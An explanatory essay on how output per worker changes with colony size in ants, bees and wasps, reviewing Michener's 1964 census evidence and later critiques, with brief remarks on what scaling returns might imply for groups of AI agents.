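# Colony size and output per worker in social insects, and what it implies for collectives of AI agents

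## What output per worker means and how it can change with colony size

Ants, honey bees, bumble bees and many wasps live in colonies, in which a few members breed and the rest feed, house and defend the young. Colonies vary greatly in size. A paper wasp nest may hold a dozen adults. *Sociometry and Sociogenesis of Colonies of the Fire Ant Solenopsis Invicta* (Tschinkel, 1993) estimated that nests of one fire ant species in northern Florida held from about 250 to 334,000 workers.

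The entomologist Charles Michener reported in 1964 that output per worker falls as colonies get bigger. Most of the biologists who cited him took this as settled until Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022) challenged it in *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera*. (The Hymenoptera are the insect order of ants, bees and wasps.) People who run groups of AI agents now face a similar question, whether the thousandth agent adds as much as the tenth. Much of the disagreement about insects comes from people using "output", "efficiency" and "diminishing returns" to mean different things.

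### The colony and its life cycle

A queen lays most or all of a colony's eggs. Many of her daughters become workers, which build the nest, forage and rear the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae). At some point the colony also raises reproductives (males and future queens), which leave to mate. In ants, the males die soon after mating, and only a small fraction of the young queens survive to start nests. Workers leave few or no descendants themselves, but a colony that raises more workers early can raise more reproductives later.

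Biologists divide this cycle into a founding stage, a growth stage (often called "ergonomic") and a reproductive stage. The paper wasp *Polistes gallicus* goes through all three in one warm season. *Parental manipulation of offspring size in social groups* describes how a queen that has survived the winter starts a paper nest alone in spring, lays eggs and feeds the larvae herself. Her first brood is entirely female and grows up to be workers, which take over most of the foraging and brood care while she keeps laying. Then the reproductives (males and future queens) emerge, mate and disperse. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers, 2025) reports that the productive season lasted 97 days in nests near Barcelona and that reproductives began to appear about 70% of the way through it.

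Other species have different life cycles. Honey bees and some tropical wasps found new colonies by swarming, so a queen starts out with many workers. Honey bee and fire ant colonies also live for years and reproduce repeatedly. Tschinkel found that the share of a fire ant colony's annual production that goes into reproductives jumps when the colony has between 20,000 and 50,000 workers, then stays at about a third in larger colonies. A colony's size also depends on the date. Fire ant colonies shrink every spring, when they make reproductives and don't replace the workers that die. The colonies he dug up in January averaged 162,000 workers, and those he dug up around the start of June averaged 66,000.

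### Per-capita productivity and efficiency

Colony size, N, usually means the number of adult females in the nest, nearly all of them workers, though some studies use the colony's total mass instead. **Per-capita productivity** is a measured output divided by N. The output can be anything a researcher can count or weigh, such as comb cells, larvae, honey, or new queens.

**Efficiency** is a stricter measure. Jeanne and colleagues define it as all forms of colony output divided by all forms of input over a standard period, ideally with both in units of energy. Output includes the nest, stored food, defence and the upkeep of adults that do no work. Almost nobody can measure all of that. The best practical substitute Jeanne and colleagues identify is the mass of brood a colony produces per worker per day, and only a minority of studies include it.

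Per-capita productivity can fall while efficiency stays the same, because a colony changes what it produces as it ages. In an imaginary case from Jeanne and colleagues, the average worker brings home enough food either to rear two young or to maintain two adults. A growing colony with 50 workers puts everything into brood and has 100 young in the nest, or 2.0 per worker. An older colony has 200 workers, 350 young, and 50 adult males and future queens that eat but don't work. Counting only the brood gives 350/200 = 1.75 per worker, so per-capita productivity has fallen. But the 50 idle adults took up food that would have reared another 50 young. Including those gives 400/200 = 2.0, the same as in the small colony, so efficiency has not changed. If 25 of the future queens look just like workers and the researcher counts them as workers, measured productivity drops further, from 1.75 to about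 1.56.

Efficiency also leaves out survival. Jeanne and colleagues calculate it from living colonies only, on the grounds that a failed colony has no rate of work to measure. This is defensible, but it omits deaths that affect natural selection. Suppose small colonies rear 2.0 young per worker but half of the colonies die before reproducing, while large colonies rear 1.75 and all survive. The small colonies are more efficient, but the average over every colony that started is 1.0 for small colonies and 1.75 for large ones, so selection would favour the large ones. Even if efficiency really does fall with colony size, that doesn't show that large colonies are at a disadvantage.

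### The scaling exponent

Researchers commonly summarise the effect of size with a power law:

Y = aN^b

Here Y is the colony's total output, a is a constant that sets the units, and b is the scaling exponent. Dividing both sides by N gives the output per worker:

Y/N = aN^(b−1)

Differentiating Y with respect to N gives the **marginal output**, the extra output from one more member:

dY/dN = baN^(b−1) = b × (Y/N)

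If a colony's output is proportional to its number of workers raised to the power b, one more worker adds b times the average output per worker. With b = 0.75, that is three quarters of the average. A colony with ten times the workers then produces 10^0.75 = 5.6 times the output, so its output per worker is 0.56 times that of the smaller colony.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log Y = log a + b log N, so b is the slope of output against colony size on logarithmic axes. If b equals 1, the relation is isometric and output per worker does not change with size. If b is below 1, the relation is hypometric and output per worker falls as colonies grow. If b is above 1, the relation is hypermetric and output per worker rises.

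Insects provide examples of slopes below 1, close to 1 and above 1. Tschinkel found that the number of worker pupae in fire ant colonies rose with colony size with an exponent of 0.616, so a colony ten times as large had only 4.1 times the pupae. In the Barcelona wasps, the output of reproductives rose in proportion to the number of workers a colony had raised. Di Pietro and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from 1, though they had only 12 colonies. *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* gives an example of a slope above 1. It compares strong and weak hives per frame of bees (a frame is the removable sheet of comb that beekeepers use as a counting unit). During the sweet chestnut bloom, a frame of bees in a strong colony was 1.3 times as productive as one in a weak colony.

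The exponent depends on the measure of colony size. Tschinkel's 0.616 relates pupae to the total mass of the workers, but bigger fire ant colonies have heavier workers. He found that total worker mass rises as the 1.20 power of worker number. Combining the two fitted lines, which is only a rough method, gives an exponent of about 0.74 for pupae against the number of workers. Ten times the workers would then go with about 5.5 times the pupae, so output per worker falls noticeably less than output per unit of worker mass.

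A single exponent can also hide the fact that gains from size shrink as colonies grow. In older measurements by the bee researcher C. L. Farrar, a colony of 30,000 bees made 38% more honey per bee than one half its size. Compared with that same small colony of 15,000, the yield per bee was 48% higher at 45,000 bees and 54% higher at 60,000. The first doubling in size therefore implies a b of roughly 1.46, but the second raised the yield per bee by only about 12% (b of roughly 1.16).

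When Y is something the colony uses up, such as energy, an exponent below 1 is favorable. *Scaling of work and energy use in social insect colonies* (Fewell and Harrison, 2016) reports that larger colonies use less energy per gram, so the exponent for energy use is below 1.

### Falling averages, ceilings and peaks

"Diminishing returns" can describe at least three curves, with very different consequences for a group deciding whether to grow. The table gives a formula for each, with invented constants.

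| Total output Y | N | Total | Per worker | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit: N^0.75 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| | 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| | 1,000 | 178 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Nears a ceiling: 100N/(N+100) | 10 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Peaks, then falls: N − N²/1,250 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | 100 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
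| | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Output per worker falls steadily in all three. With N^0.75, the total grows without limit, and the thousandth worker still adds 0.13, about a third of what the tenth adds. With 100N/(N+100), the total can never pass 100, and the thousandth worker adds almost nothing. **Saturation** means that the total approaches a ceiling in this way. With N − N²/1,250, the total peaks at 625 workers and each additional worker reduces it, as happens when workers block each other's way.

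**Output per worker can fall while total output is still rising, so a falling average is not evidence of saturation.** In fire ants, every measure of production that Tschinkel took rose with colony size, though most rose more slowly than size did, and nothing in this pattern points to a ceiling within the sizes he sampled. To show saturation, a researcher has to show that marginal output, the amount one more member adds, is close to zero in the largest groups. Direct evidence on marginal output exists for some very small groups. *Predictors of nest growth* reports that in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, an added wasp contributes less to nest growth the larger the group already is. The likeliest reason is that the residents work less when a newcomer arrives, since newcomers seem to work at least as hard as the others.

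A good fit over a fourfold range of colony sizes is weak evidence about output at a hundred times the size, because different curves can be nearly identical over the smaller range. Under the ceiling formula, output rises from 33 to 67 as colonies grow from 50 to 200 workers. A power law with b = 0.5 matches both endpoints and gives 47 at 100 workers, where the ceiling formula gives 50. No census of wild colonies is precise enough to detect that gap. At 10,000 workers, however, the power law gives 471 and the ceiling formula gives 99.

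The other common method, which Jeanne and colleagues describe, can mislead in a similar way. Researchers fit a curve with a squared term, Y = c + m₁N + m₂N², and test whether m₂ differs from zero. A negative m₂ is reasonable evidence of diminishing returns. But every parabola with a negative squared term has a peak, and a peak beyond the largest colony in the sample comes from the choice of formula rather than from the insects.

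These differences are also the reason for asking the question of AI. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps, and a collective is several such agents working on the same question or on parts of one task. If returns to size keep rising, one large unified system should outcompete many small ones, and development should drift towards a few very large collectives. If returns level off, that pressure weakens, because past some size an operator gains little by adding agents. The in-between case is the awkward one. Under N^0.75, ten separate groups of 100 produce 316 units between them and one group of 1,000 produces 178, so anyone paying for agents would do better to split them up. Yet the group of 1,000 still outproduces any *single* group of 100 by more than five to one, and in a contest where only the best-performing group wins, it wins. Whether b is above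 or below 1 doesn't settle the matter until one knows what kind of contest it is. (Nor is N itself simple for AI, since agents that share the same errors may be worth far fewer independent ones, a number called the effective team size.)

### Comparing colonies and comparing species

A statement that "larger colonies do X" may refer to larger colonies within one species or to species that typically have larger colonies. Only comparisons within a species are relevant to what happens when a colony gains workers. Jeanne and colleagues do not pool species when estimating the effect of size on efficiency, because species differ in how they divide effort among growth, maintenance and reproduction, and in when they switch from one to another.

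Pooling species can mislead, as an invented example shows. One species has colonies of 20 to 40 workers and rears two young per worker at every colony size. Another has colonies of 2,000 to 4,000 workers and rears one young per worker at every size, perhaps because its workers also build a thick nest wall. Within each species, b is exactly 1. But a line from the smallest colony of the first species (20 workers, 40 young) to the smallest of the second (2,000 workers, 2,000 young) has an exponent of 0.85, which wrongly suggests that output per worker falls as a colony of either species grows.

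Comparisons across species are better suited to studying how traits evolve along with colony size. Turner, Werner and colleagues used data from 794 ant species to test whether larger colonies select for more division of labour or the other way around. No study of a single species could answer that, because the number of worker castes in a species hardly varies from nest to nest.

Even within a species, researchers can either compare different colonies at the same stage or follow one colony as it grows. The second approach mixes the effects of size and age, since a colony that has doubled in size has usually also moved on in its life cycle. Di Pietro and colleagues found a flat output per worker in their wasps, as described above, but when they plotted the colony's output of reproductives against the share of early daughters that stayed to help, the line curved upwards. Early workers raise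 more workers, which raise more again before the season ends. A colony can therefore get increasing returns from early helping even when each worker is only as productive as in a smaller nest.

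## Nest censuses: Michener's 1964 finding and what his counts left out

### What Michener counted

Michener wanted to know how efficiently the females of a colony produce new males and future queens, but hardly anyone had counted those. Biologists did have nest censuses, in which someone digs up or cuts down a nest once and counts the adults and young inside. In *Reproductive efficiency in relation to colony size in hymenopterous societies*, Michener (1964) compiled counts for 18 species of ants, bees and wasps, most of them from other people's work. He gave most attention to species that live in very small groups and have no worker caste or only a weakly distinct one. For each nest, he divided the number of young, or a stand-in such as the number of cells with eggs, by the number of adult females.

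Total output rose with colony size in all 18 species, but output per female fell in 16 of them. In species whose females sometimes nest alone, the lone females had the most young per female. Michener concluded that social interactions that lower efficiency as colonies grow "must be common".

Michener counted brood in place of reproductives, reasoning that a colony that is good at raising workers should also be good at raising reproductives. Some later evidence supports him. In *Ant Colonies Do Not Trade-Off Reproduction against Maintenance*, a laboratory study of the ant *Cardiocondyla obscurior*, the colonies that invested more in workers also invested more in reproductives. But those ants had unlimited food, so no colony had to choose between the two. Even if the two go together over a colony's whole life, a colony may be raising many workers and few reproductives, or the reverse, on the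 day somebody collects its nest.

Jeanne and colleagues went back to the 14 data sets behind Michener's paper. The main ones were these:

| Insects | Colonies or groups | What he used as output | Output per female in larger colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bee *Ruizantheda divaricata* | 9 | Cells with eggs, small larvae or pollen | No trend |
| Sweat bee *Augochloropsis sparsilis* | 38–77 | Same | Falls |
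| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum imitatum* | 109 | Same | Falls |
| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum rhytidophorum* | 69 | Same | Falls |
| Bumble bee *Bombus pensylvanicus* | 24 | All offspring raised in the season | Rises |
| Honey bee, summer colonies | 51 | Sealed brood cells | Falls |
| Eleven swarm-founding wasps, pooled | 49 | Cells with eggs | Falls |
| Ant *Myrmica rubra*, after winter | 12 | Larvae | No trend |
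| *Myrmica rubra*, laboratory groups | 7–9 | Growth or survival of 50 larvae | Falls on most measures |

The decline in "all but two of 18 species" does not amount to 16 separate confirmations, because 11 of the 18 are wasps that Michener had to pool, having too few nests of each. When Jeanne and colleagues ran a statistical test on those 49 wasp nests, they found no significant trend. Without the wasps and the two exceptions, five species remain: three sweat bees, the honey bee and one ant. In the ant, the decline appears only in laboratory groups.

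### How the pattern became a paradox, and then a rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a female wasp can rear three young alone or help a group of four rear eight, which is two each. Females with an inherited tendency to nest alone should then leave more descendants, and group living should die out. In species whose workers can't found nests, selection should instead favour colonies that stop growing early. Yet honey bees live in colonies of tens of thousands and some ants in colonies of hundreds of thousands. So if output per female falls with size, large colonies must have some advantage that makes up for the loss.

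Michael Brian had already studied colony size and efficiency in ants in the 1950s, but Michener was the first to review how efficiency changes with size within species across the ants, bees and wasps. Others then came to treat his finding as established. According to Jeanne and colleagues, E. O. Wilson called it the "reproductivity effect" in 1971 and an "anti-social factor" in 1975, and Michener himself called it a rule in 1974. Wenzel and Pickering (1991) called it "Michener's paradox" in *Cooperative foraging, productivity, and the central limit theorem*, which proposed that foraging in groups brings an automatic statistical benefit. By 2021 the 1964 paper had nearly 300 citations, most of them uncritical. In a typical case, *The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants* mentions higher output per worker in small colonies in passing, as a known fact.

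Biologists had reason to believe it because the pattern kept turning up. Clouse (2001), in *Some Effects of Group Size on the Output of Beginning Nests*, listed 26 measurements from Michener's paper and from work by others. Output per female fell with group size in 20 of them, rose in two and showed no significant trend in four. But most of these researchers had also divided a count of cells, eggs or young by the number of females, so a bias in that method would have affected their results too, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

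### The survival reply

To explain the paradox, Michener suggested that large colonies defend themselves better and keep conditions in the nest steadier, which makes up for lower output per female, according to *Per-capita productivity in a social wasp* (Bouwma, Nordheim and Jeanne 2006).

As the previous section showed, better survival can outweigh lower output per worker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of small colonies survive and raise 2.0 offspring per worker, while 60% of large colonies survive and raise 1.5. Averaged over all the colonies that started, small colonies raise 0.4 offspring per worker and large ones raise 0.9. Large colonies would have the higher average at any survival rate above about 27%, so a moderate advantage in survival is enough to offset a 25% loss in output per worker.

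Clouse studied 99 new nests of the paper wasp *Mischocyttarus mexicanus* in Florida, and 80% of them failed within 20 days. He had removed females from many of these nests and harassed the lone females on others, so undisturbed nests may do better. Still, he estimated that a researcher would have to follow several hundred nests to have a few left at the end, which helps explain why so few people have counted reproductives directly.

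If output per worker does decline as Michener found, better survival explains why large colonies exist anyway. It doesn't show whether workers in large colonies do less.

Because a census includes only living nests, differences in survival can also make output per worker appear to fall with colony size when it doesn't. Suppose that in every size class half the colonies rear 3.0 young per worker and half rear 1.0. Large colonies all survive, so a census of them gives an average of 2.0. Among small colonies, the less productive half die before the census, so the average is 3.0. A researcher would report that output per worker falls by a third with size, even though size has no effect on it. Jeanne and colleagues, who leave out failed colonies, acknowledge that this biases the results towards Michener's pattern if inefficient or small colonies fail more often.

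### Colonies at different stages

Jeanne and colleagues give most weight to the objection that Michener's samples mixed young and mature colonies. In their imaginary example from the previous section, brood per worker falls from 2.0 in the growing colony of 50 workers to 1.75 in the mature one of 200, or to about 1.56 with the miscounted queens, though every worker forages equally well. Fitting a scaling exponent to the two nests would give 0.90, or 0.83 with the miscount, instead of the true value of 1, which would look like modest diminishing returns.

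Several of Michener's data sets are open to this objection. Two researchers had collected his swarm-founding wasps in Guyana, where there is no cold winter to synchronise colonies, so they are at every stage at any time of year. Several of the larger nests contained adult males, which the workers have to feed. Other large colonies may have been about to swarm and so may have cut back on brood.

The honey bee data have a similar problem. One set came from C. L. Farrar, who counted sealed brood in Massachusetts hives in May, when populous colonies start to raise males and small ones have not yet started. Some of his colonies were certainly raising males, because he reported cutting the heads off the male brood at each count. Michener's measure left out male brood, so it probably understated the output of the largest colonies most.

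Season matters for the sweat bees too. Michener's nests of *Augochloropsis sparsilis* were collected at Curitiba in southern Brazil over more than four months, while the founding females were probably dying off and the cells they had filled were accumulating. A nest from late in the season would then have few females and many cells, which makes small colonies look productive. His nests of *Ruizantheda divaricata* from the same place were all collected within a single month, and they showed no decline in output per female with colony size. But the comparison is weak because there were only nine nests and the two samples were of different species.

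A small sample with no trend is weak evidence either way. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* found no link between colony size and output per head, but the study had a calculated 28% to 58% chance of detecting a fairly large effect, depending on the group of nests. The same caution applies to Michener's samples of nine sweat bee nests and twelve ant colonies.

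One of Michener's data sets avoids the problem of stages because it isn't a census. Morgan Webb, a doctoral student in Nebraska, housed bumble bee colonies and marked every worker, male and future queen that emerged over most of the colony cycle, so he could divide all the reproductives a colony raised by all the workers it had used to raise them. In Jeanne and colleagues' analysis of 24 of these colonies, output per worker rose with size. By their fitted line, a colony that raised 50 workers produced about 0.47 reproductives per worker, and one that raised 100 produced about 1.04. Two other bumble bee species in Webb's study showed the same pattern. The bumble bees were one of Michener's two exceptions, and Jeanne and colleagues suggest that he could have concluded from them that workers in larger groups are more efficient. One genus is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, though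 Webb's method was the best behind any of Michener's data.

### Eggs, escaped wasps and a fixed supply of larvae

For the swarm-founding wasps, Michener counted eggs, reasoning that the females who had recently produced them were still in the nest. But the number of eggs levels off early, once eggs hatch as fast as the queens lay them, while the number of adults keeps changing. Polybia colonies lose about half of their founding swarm in the roughly 30 days before the first new workers emerge.

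Suppose a swarm starts with 200 adults, its queens lay 40 eggs a day, and each egg hatches after five days. From day 5 onwards the nest always holds 200 eggs. About 183 adults are alive on day 5, which gives 1.1 eggs per adult. By day 30 only 100 adults are left, and there are 2.0 eggs per adult. (The halving of the swarm comes from real wasps, but the other numbers are invented.) Then new workers emerge, and by the time the colony has 400 adults there are 0.5 eggs per adult, if the queens still lay at the same rate. Anyone who collected a few dozen such nests at random would find a convincing decline in eggs per adult with colony size, but only because the nests were collected at different stages.

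Collectors also miss adults. Foragers are out if the nest is taken by day, and in Guyana some wasps, sometimes many, escaped as the nest came down. Missing the same share of every colony would not affect the comparison, but missing a single wasp inflates output per female more in a small colony than in a large one. A nest with four females and eight young has 2.0 young per female, but a collector who misses one female will record 2.7. With 40 females and the same true ratio, missing one raises the figure only to 2.05.

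The ant experiments fail for a simpler reason. To find the best ratio of larvae to workers, Brian gave each group of 5 to 320 workers 50 larvae and as much food as they wanted. Five workers could therefore rear at most ten larvae each, and 320 workers at most 0.16 each, however efficient they were. Michener acknowledged that this limit forced output per worker to fall in the largest groups, but he still plotted the results.

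### Food stores and the weight of the young

Michener's brood counts leave out honey. Large honey bee colonies raise less brood per bee than small ones, but they store more honey per bee, as Farrar's figures in the previous section showed. Jeanne and colleagues think that converting brood and honey into a common unit would take too many assumptions, so it is unknown whether total output per bee rises or falls with colony size. The honey advantage may also not hold for the largest colonies, since weight gain flattened among the strongest hives in three of the four field trials in *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity*.

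Counting the young instead of weighing them causes another error. In many species a future queen is far heavier than a worker, but a count treats them as equal. In the common wasp *Vespula vulgaris*, larger colonies appear less efficient when brood is counted, but the decline disappeared when Jeanne and colleagues recalculated the same nests using pupal weight. They also found 28 data sets, from 18 species, in which researchers had reported both counts and weights. In 26 of them, weight gave a higher scaling exponent than the count did, and usually one closer to 1. This is probably their most useful check on the literature, because it compares the two measures on the same colonies, so it doesn't depend on guesses about what went wrong in a particular sample.

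Weighing offspring may not always remove the decline. Clouse measured the output of his Florida wasps in several ways, with conflicting results. In nests begun by several females, larger groups added more offspring per female per day but less offspring weight. The number of new cells per female showed no clear trend. Clouse's explanation is that small groups put most of their food into one larva, to get a guard for the nest quickly, while large groups spread it over many. Each result rests on only ten or eleven nests, so the correlations are shaky, but they are a reason not to treat any single measure as output.

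Nest counts also leave out how long each nest took to develop. Clouse cut down some nests and let the wasps start again so that he knew when each new nest began. Groups of four or more females took 22 days to bring their first offspring to the cocoon stage, and smaller groups took about 25. If he had compared nests at that stage without accounting for time, he would have understated the daily output of the larger groups by roughly 13% relative to the smaller ones.

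### What a single census can establish

Jeanne and colleagues conclude that none of the 14 data sets is compelling evidence that efficiency falls with colony size. They don't claim the opposite, since nobody can go back and correct the counts for stage, season or escaped wasps. For most of these samples they showed that a bias was present and identified its direction, but they couldn't measure how much of the decline it explains. In the 109 nests of *Lasioglossum imitatum*, it might explain all of the decline or a small part.

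A census is more reliable when every nest is at the same stage, ideally just before the first daughters emerge. Every adult is then a founder who has done some of the work, and together they have produced the nest and brood. If output per female still falls with group size in such a sample, the decline is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the census.

Some evidence of this kind does favour Michener. Clouse's lone females added 0.96 milligrams of offspring a day, against 0.57 per female in groups, and they also did better on his other measures. He had removed sisters from the groups, which may have set the groups back, but he had also deliberately disturbed the lone females. Michener's pattern has held up best in small founding groups. The 2022 meta-analysis found no general loss of efficiency, except in sweat bees and paper wasps that start nests without a swarm.

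Even a census of nests at the same stage has a weakness, and this one biases the comparison against Michener's finding. Colonies of the same age differ in size partly because some have been better at turning food into offspring, or have had better luck. Suppose two colonies start on the same day, one of them beside a rich patch of flowers. A month later that colony has 40 workers and 100 brood, or 2.5 brood per worker, while the other has 20 workers and 40 brood, or 2.0 per worker. The flowers caused the difference, and giving the smaller colony 20 more workers might well lower its output per worker. Differences like this could mask real diminishing returns, making output per worker look flat or even rising as colonies get larger. Webb's bumble bees are open to the same doubt. Collecting more nests wouldn't settle the question, which requires an experiment that changes colony size and measures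 the effect on output per worker.

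## Colonies followed or set up by experimenters

Researchers can compare colonies of different sizes at the same stage of life in several ways. They can follow each colony for most of its cycle, or count a colony, wait a fixed time and count it again. Some tropical wasps build a new nest after losing the old one, so researchers can return colonies of any age to the founding stage by destroying their nests. In species that tolerate artificial nests, researchers can also assemble colonies with a chosen number of workers.

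| Design | What it controls | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Following a colony through its life | Stage, and most forms of output | Good queens and rich sites produce both large colonies and high output |
| Counting twice | Stage and time | The same, plus costs that appear after the second count |
| Resetting to the founding stage | Stage and time | The same, plus the disturbance of losing a nest |
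| Assembling colonies | Stage, time and size | Limits on space, food or eggs in the laboratory |

Only assembling colonies separates size from the other reasons why some colonies do well, such as a good queen or a rich site. (Clouse removed females from some of his wasp nests, which is a rough way of choosing the size in the field.)

The result also depends on whether the researcher stops after a fixed number of days or at a fixed stage. Jeanne and colleagues point out that founding swarms lose adults at a daily rate that doesn't depend on swarm size, but small swarms take longer to reach a given stage. Suppose half the remaining founders die every 30 days, and a large swarm rears its first adults by day 25 and a small one by day 30. At that stage, the large swarm has 56% of its founders left and the small one has 50%. If both produced the same amount per original founder, dividing by the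 surviving founders would make the small swarm look 12% more productive.

### Bumble bees followed for a season

Morgan Webb's bumble bees come closest to a full account of what colonies used and what they produced. For *Bombus pensylvanicus*, Jeanne and colleagues fitted this line to 24 colonies, where W is the number of workers a colony raised over the season:

reproductives per worker = 0.0113W − 0.092

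Multiplying output per worker by the number of workers, W, gives total output, and differentiating that gives the marginal output, 0.0226W − 0.092. At 50 workers, one more worker goes with about 1.04 more reproductives, more than twice the average of 0.47 per worker. A colony that raises 100 workers has 4.4 times as many reproductives as one that raises 50.

Workers are unlikely to become that much better at their jobs just because there are more of them. Webb did not assign colonies their sizes, so part of the rise may come from better queens or sites. Four of the 24 colonies raised no reproductives, but Jeanne and colleagues included them because the colonies had not died. If those four were mostly small, as the fitted line suggests, including them makes the slope steeper. The line accounts for about half of the variation between colonies, and both its slope and its intercept differed significantly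 between years. The direction of Webb's result is therefore more reliable than its magnitude.

Jeanne and colleagues would also prefer to measure the input in worker-days. If workers lived 20 days in a colony of 50 and 30 days in a colony of 100 (invented lifespans), the small colony would raise about 24 reproductives from 1,000 worker-days and the large one about 104 from 3,000. The large colony would produce 2.2 times as much per worker, but only about 1.5 times as much per worker-day.

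Owen, Rodd and Plowright (1980) and Müller and Schmid-Hempel (1992) each studied one more bumble bee species, and the three studies disagree sharply about the effect of colony size. Owen and colleagues suspected that Webb had missed small colonies in the field and undercounted the males that colonies raise early in the season. If small colonies specialise in early males, Webb understated their output. Jeanne and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they don't see how missing small colonies would by itself create a rising trend.

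The later studies have a different problem, because both teams started their colonies in the laboratory. Owen's team acknowledged that queens too weak to found a colony in the wild may have founded one in the lab, which would change the mix of small colonies in the sample.

Jeanne and colleagues think differences in procedure explain the disagreement better than differences between species do, since all three of Webb's species showed the same rise. But the agreement among the three species is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person studied them all with one method, and any error in that method would have affected all of them.

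### Wasps that had to start again

*Polybia occidentalis* is a wasp of the American tropics that founds new colonies in swarms of several queens and many workers. Jeanne and Nordheim (1996), in *PRODUCTIVITY IN A SOCIAL WASP*, measured new colonies in Costa Rica over their first 25 days. The first new workers emerge at around day 30, so every adult in the nest was a founder, and the founders had produced everything else in it. This avoids the main fault in Michener's wasp data, which mixed colonies at different stages.

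The two researchers counted the cells in each nest and weighed the dried brood. Both measures rose faster than swarm size, and the squared term in their fit of total output was positive, so larger swarms produced more per wasp. This is the opposite of Michener's pattern, and it comes from the group of wasps for which his evidence was weakest.

The largest colony in each of the two years, however, produced unusually little brood. Jeanne and Nordheim offer three explanations:

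- Brood output may peak at an intermediate swarm size, with these two colonies past the peak.
- The colonies may have had too few egg-layers, since they had the lowest proportions of queens in the sample.
- They may have been mature colonies, which put a smaller share of their resources into brood.

The two explanations have different implications for the value of size. If output peaks, adding wasps to a large swarm reduces output. If queens were scarce, the extra workers were idle because there were too few larvae, and a few more queens would have given them work. There is some evidence for a shortage of queens, because the proportion of queens helped to explain brood production across colonies in one of the two years, but two colonies are too few to decide between the explanations.

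Karsai and Wenzel (1998), in *Productivity, individual-level and colony-level flexibility, and organization of work*, disputed Jeanne and Nordheim's result. They objected that the swarms came from nests the researchers had destroyed, and that nobody looked at the new colonies until day 25. They also noted that 17 of the 21 colonies fell in the lowest quarter of the size range, and that Jeanne and Nordheim had dropped the two large, unproductive nests as outliers.

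The objection about the size range is the most damaging. Only four colonies were above the lowest quarter of that range, and dropping two large ones may have left just two. A curve with a squared term is very sensitive to points at the far end, so the fitted acceleration probably describes small swarms fairly well but is weak evidence about large ones. The two dropped nests are also the only evidence in the sample about whether output turns down. Leaving them out is reasonable if they were old colonies with too few queens, but a mistake if they were ordinary colonies that had grown too big.

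The objection about destroyed nests matters less when comparing colonies of different sizes, because every colony suffered the same loss. It would still matter if large colonies recover better or worse than small ones.

Later samples of the same species did not reproduce the rise. Jeanne and colleagues list data from Bouwma, Jeanne and Howard (2005), also collected 25 days after founding, on cells in 66 colonies and brood weight in 53. Neither measure showed an effect of swarm size on output per wasp. These data deserve more weight than Jeanne and Nordheim's result, which rests on 19 colonies. However, they came from a study of gut parasites, and infection lowered colony productivity. Uneven infection would add scatter and could hide a modest effect of size.

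Bouwma and colleagues found a similar result in another swarming wasp, *Parachartergus fraternus*. In about 35 nests collected at the same age, output per female did not decline with colony size. Small colonies varied more than large ones, as chance alone would produce. If each wasp's output varies independently, the spread in a colony's average falls with the square root of its size, so the average for a swarm of 400 should vary half as much as for a swarm of 100. A researcher who happens to collect a few unusually productive small colonies will then find Michener's pattern, and one who collects a few unusually unproductive ones will find the reverse.

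A 25-day experiment also can't show what happens to the colonies afterward. Howard and Jeanne (2001), in *Wasps plan ahead*, report that new *Polybia* colonies face a dilemma because foraging more increases production but also kills more workers. According to *Group size, productivity, and information flow in social wasps*, large colonies seem to send a larger share of their workers out to forage. A large swarm could therefore look more productive at day 25 but have proportionally fewer adults left to feed the next batch of larvae. Ruling this out would require following the reset colonies until they reproduce.

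### Which output the researcher counts

Controlling for stage does not remove the problem of choosing a measure. Jeanne and colleagues list several results for the South African paper wasp *Belonogaster petiolata*, whose nests begin with two to ten females. All the measurements date from the moment when the first worker emerged:

| Output per founding female | Nests | In larger groups |
|---|---|---|
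| Cells | 37 | No effect |
| Eggs | 37 | Falls |
| Larvae | 37 | No effect |
| Pupae | 67 | Rises |

The egg counts support Michener's finding, but the pupa counts contradict it. This is likely because larvae develop faster in larger groups, as Clouse found in his Florida wasps, so more of the brood has become pupae by the time of the count. A pupa takes far more food to produce than an egg, so pupa counts are probably the better measure of how much work the wasps did.

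Early measures can also err in favour of large groups. In Ontario in the 1970s, Gibo followed nests of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, some of them in protective shelters. In 97 nests, the number of pupae per founder just before the first workers emerged did not depend on the number of founders. By the end of the season, larger founding groups had raised fewer reproductives per founder, both in 46 nests at protected sites and in 14 at exposed ones. Workers do most of the foraging once they emerge, so extra founders may matter less to the final output than they did in spring. Most arguments about proxies concern bias towards Michener's pattern, but the pattern did not show in Gibo's early pupa counts.

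A honey bee swarm founding a new colony must divide its workers among building comb, rearing brood and storing enough honey to survive the winter. Rangel and Seeley studied swarms of different sizes, and whether the larger ones did better per bee depends on which of these outputs one counts.

### One queen for all the workers

When researchers kept fire ants in laboratory colonies of different sizes, the small colonies reared more brood per worker than the larger ones. Each colony had one queen, and a queen can lay only a limited number of eggs a day, so the difference does not necessarily mean that workers in large colonies get in each other's way.

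Suppose a queen lays 100 eggs a day and each worker can rear a fifth of a larva a day. A colony of 500 workers is then just large enough to rear them all. A colony of 2,000 could rear 400 larvae a day but gets only 100, so its output per worker is a quarter as high, even though its workers are just as capable. The supply of larvae also limited Michael Brian's groups of ants, but there the experimenter set the limit by giving each group 50 larvae.

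A wild fire ant colony with one queen faces the same limit, so for that colony it is a real disadvantage of size. It is an artefact if the question is whether workers cooperate less well in large groups, because it doesn't show whether they do. *Costs of task allocation with local feedback*, which models how workers divide up jobs, treats the queen's laying rate as a limit on the work available in the short term. It also notes that hardly anyone has measured how the amount of available work changes with the number of workers.

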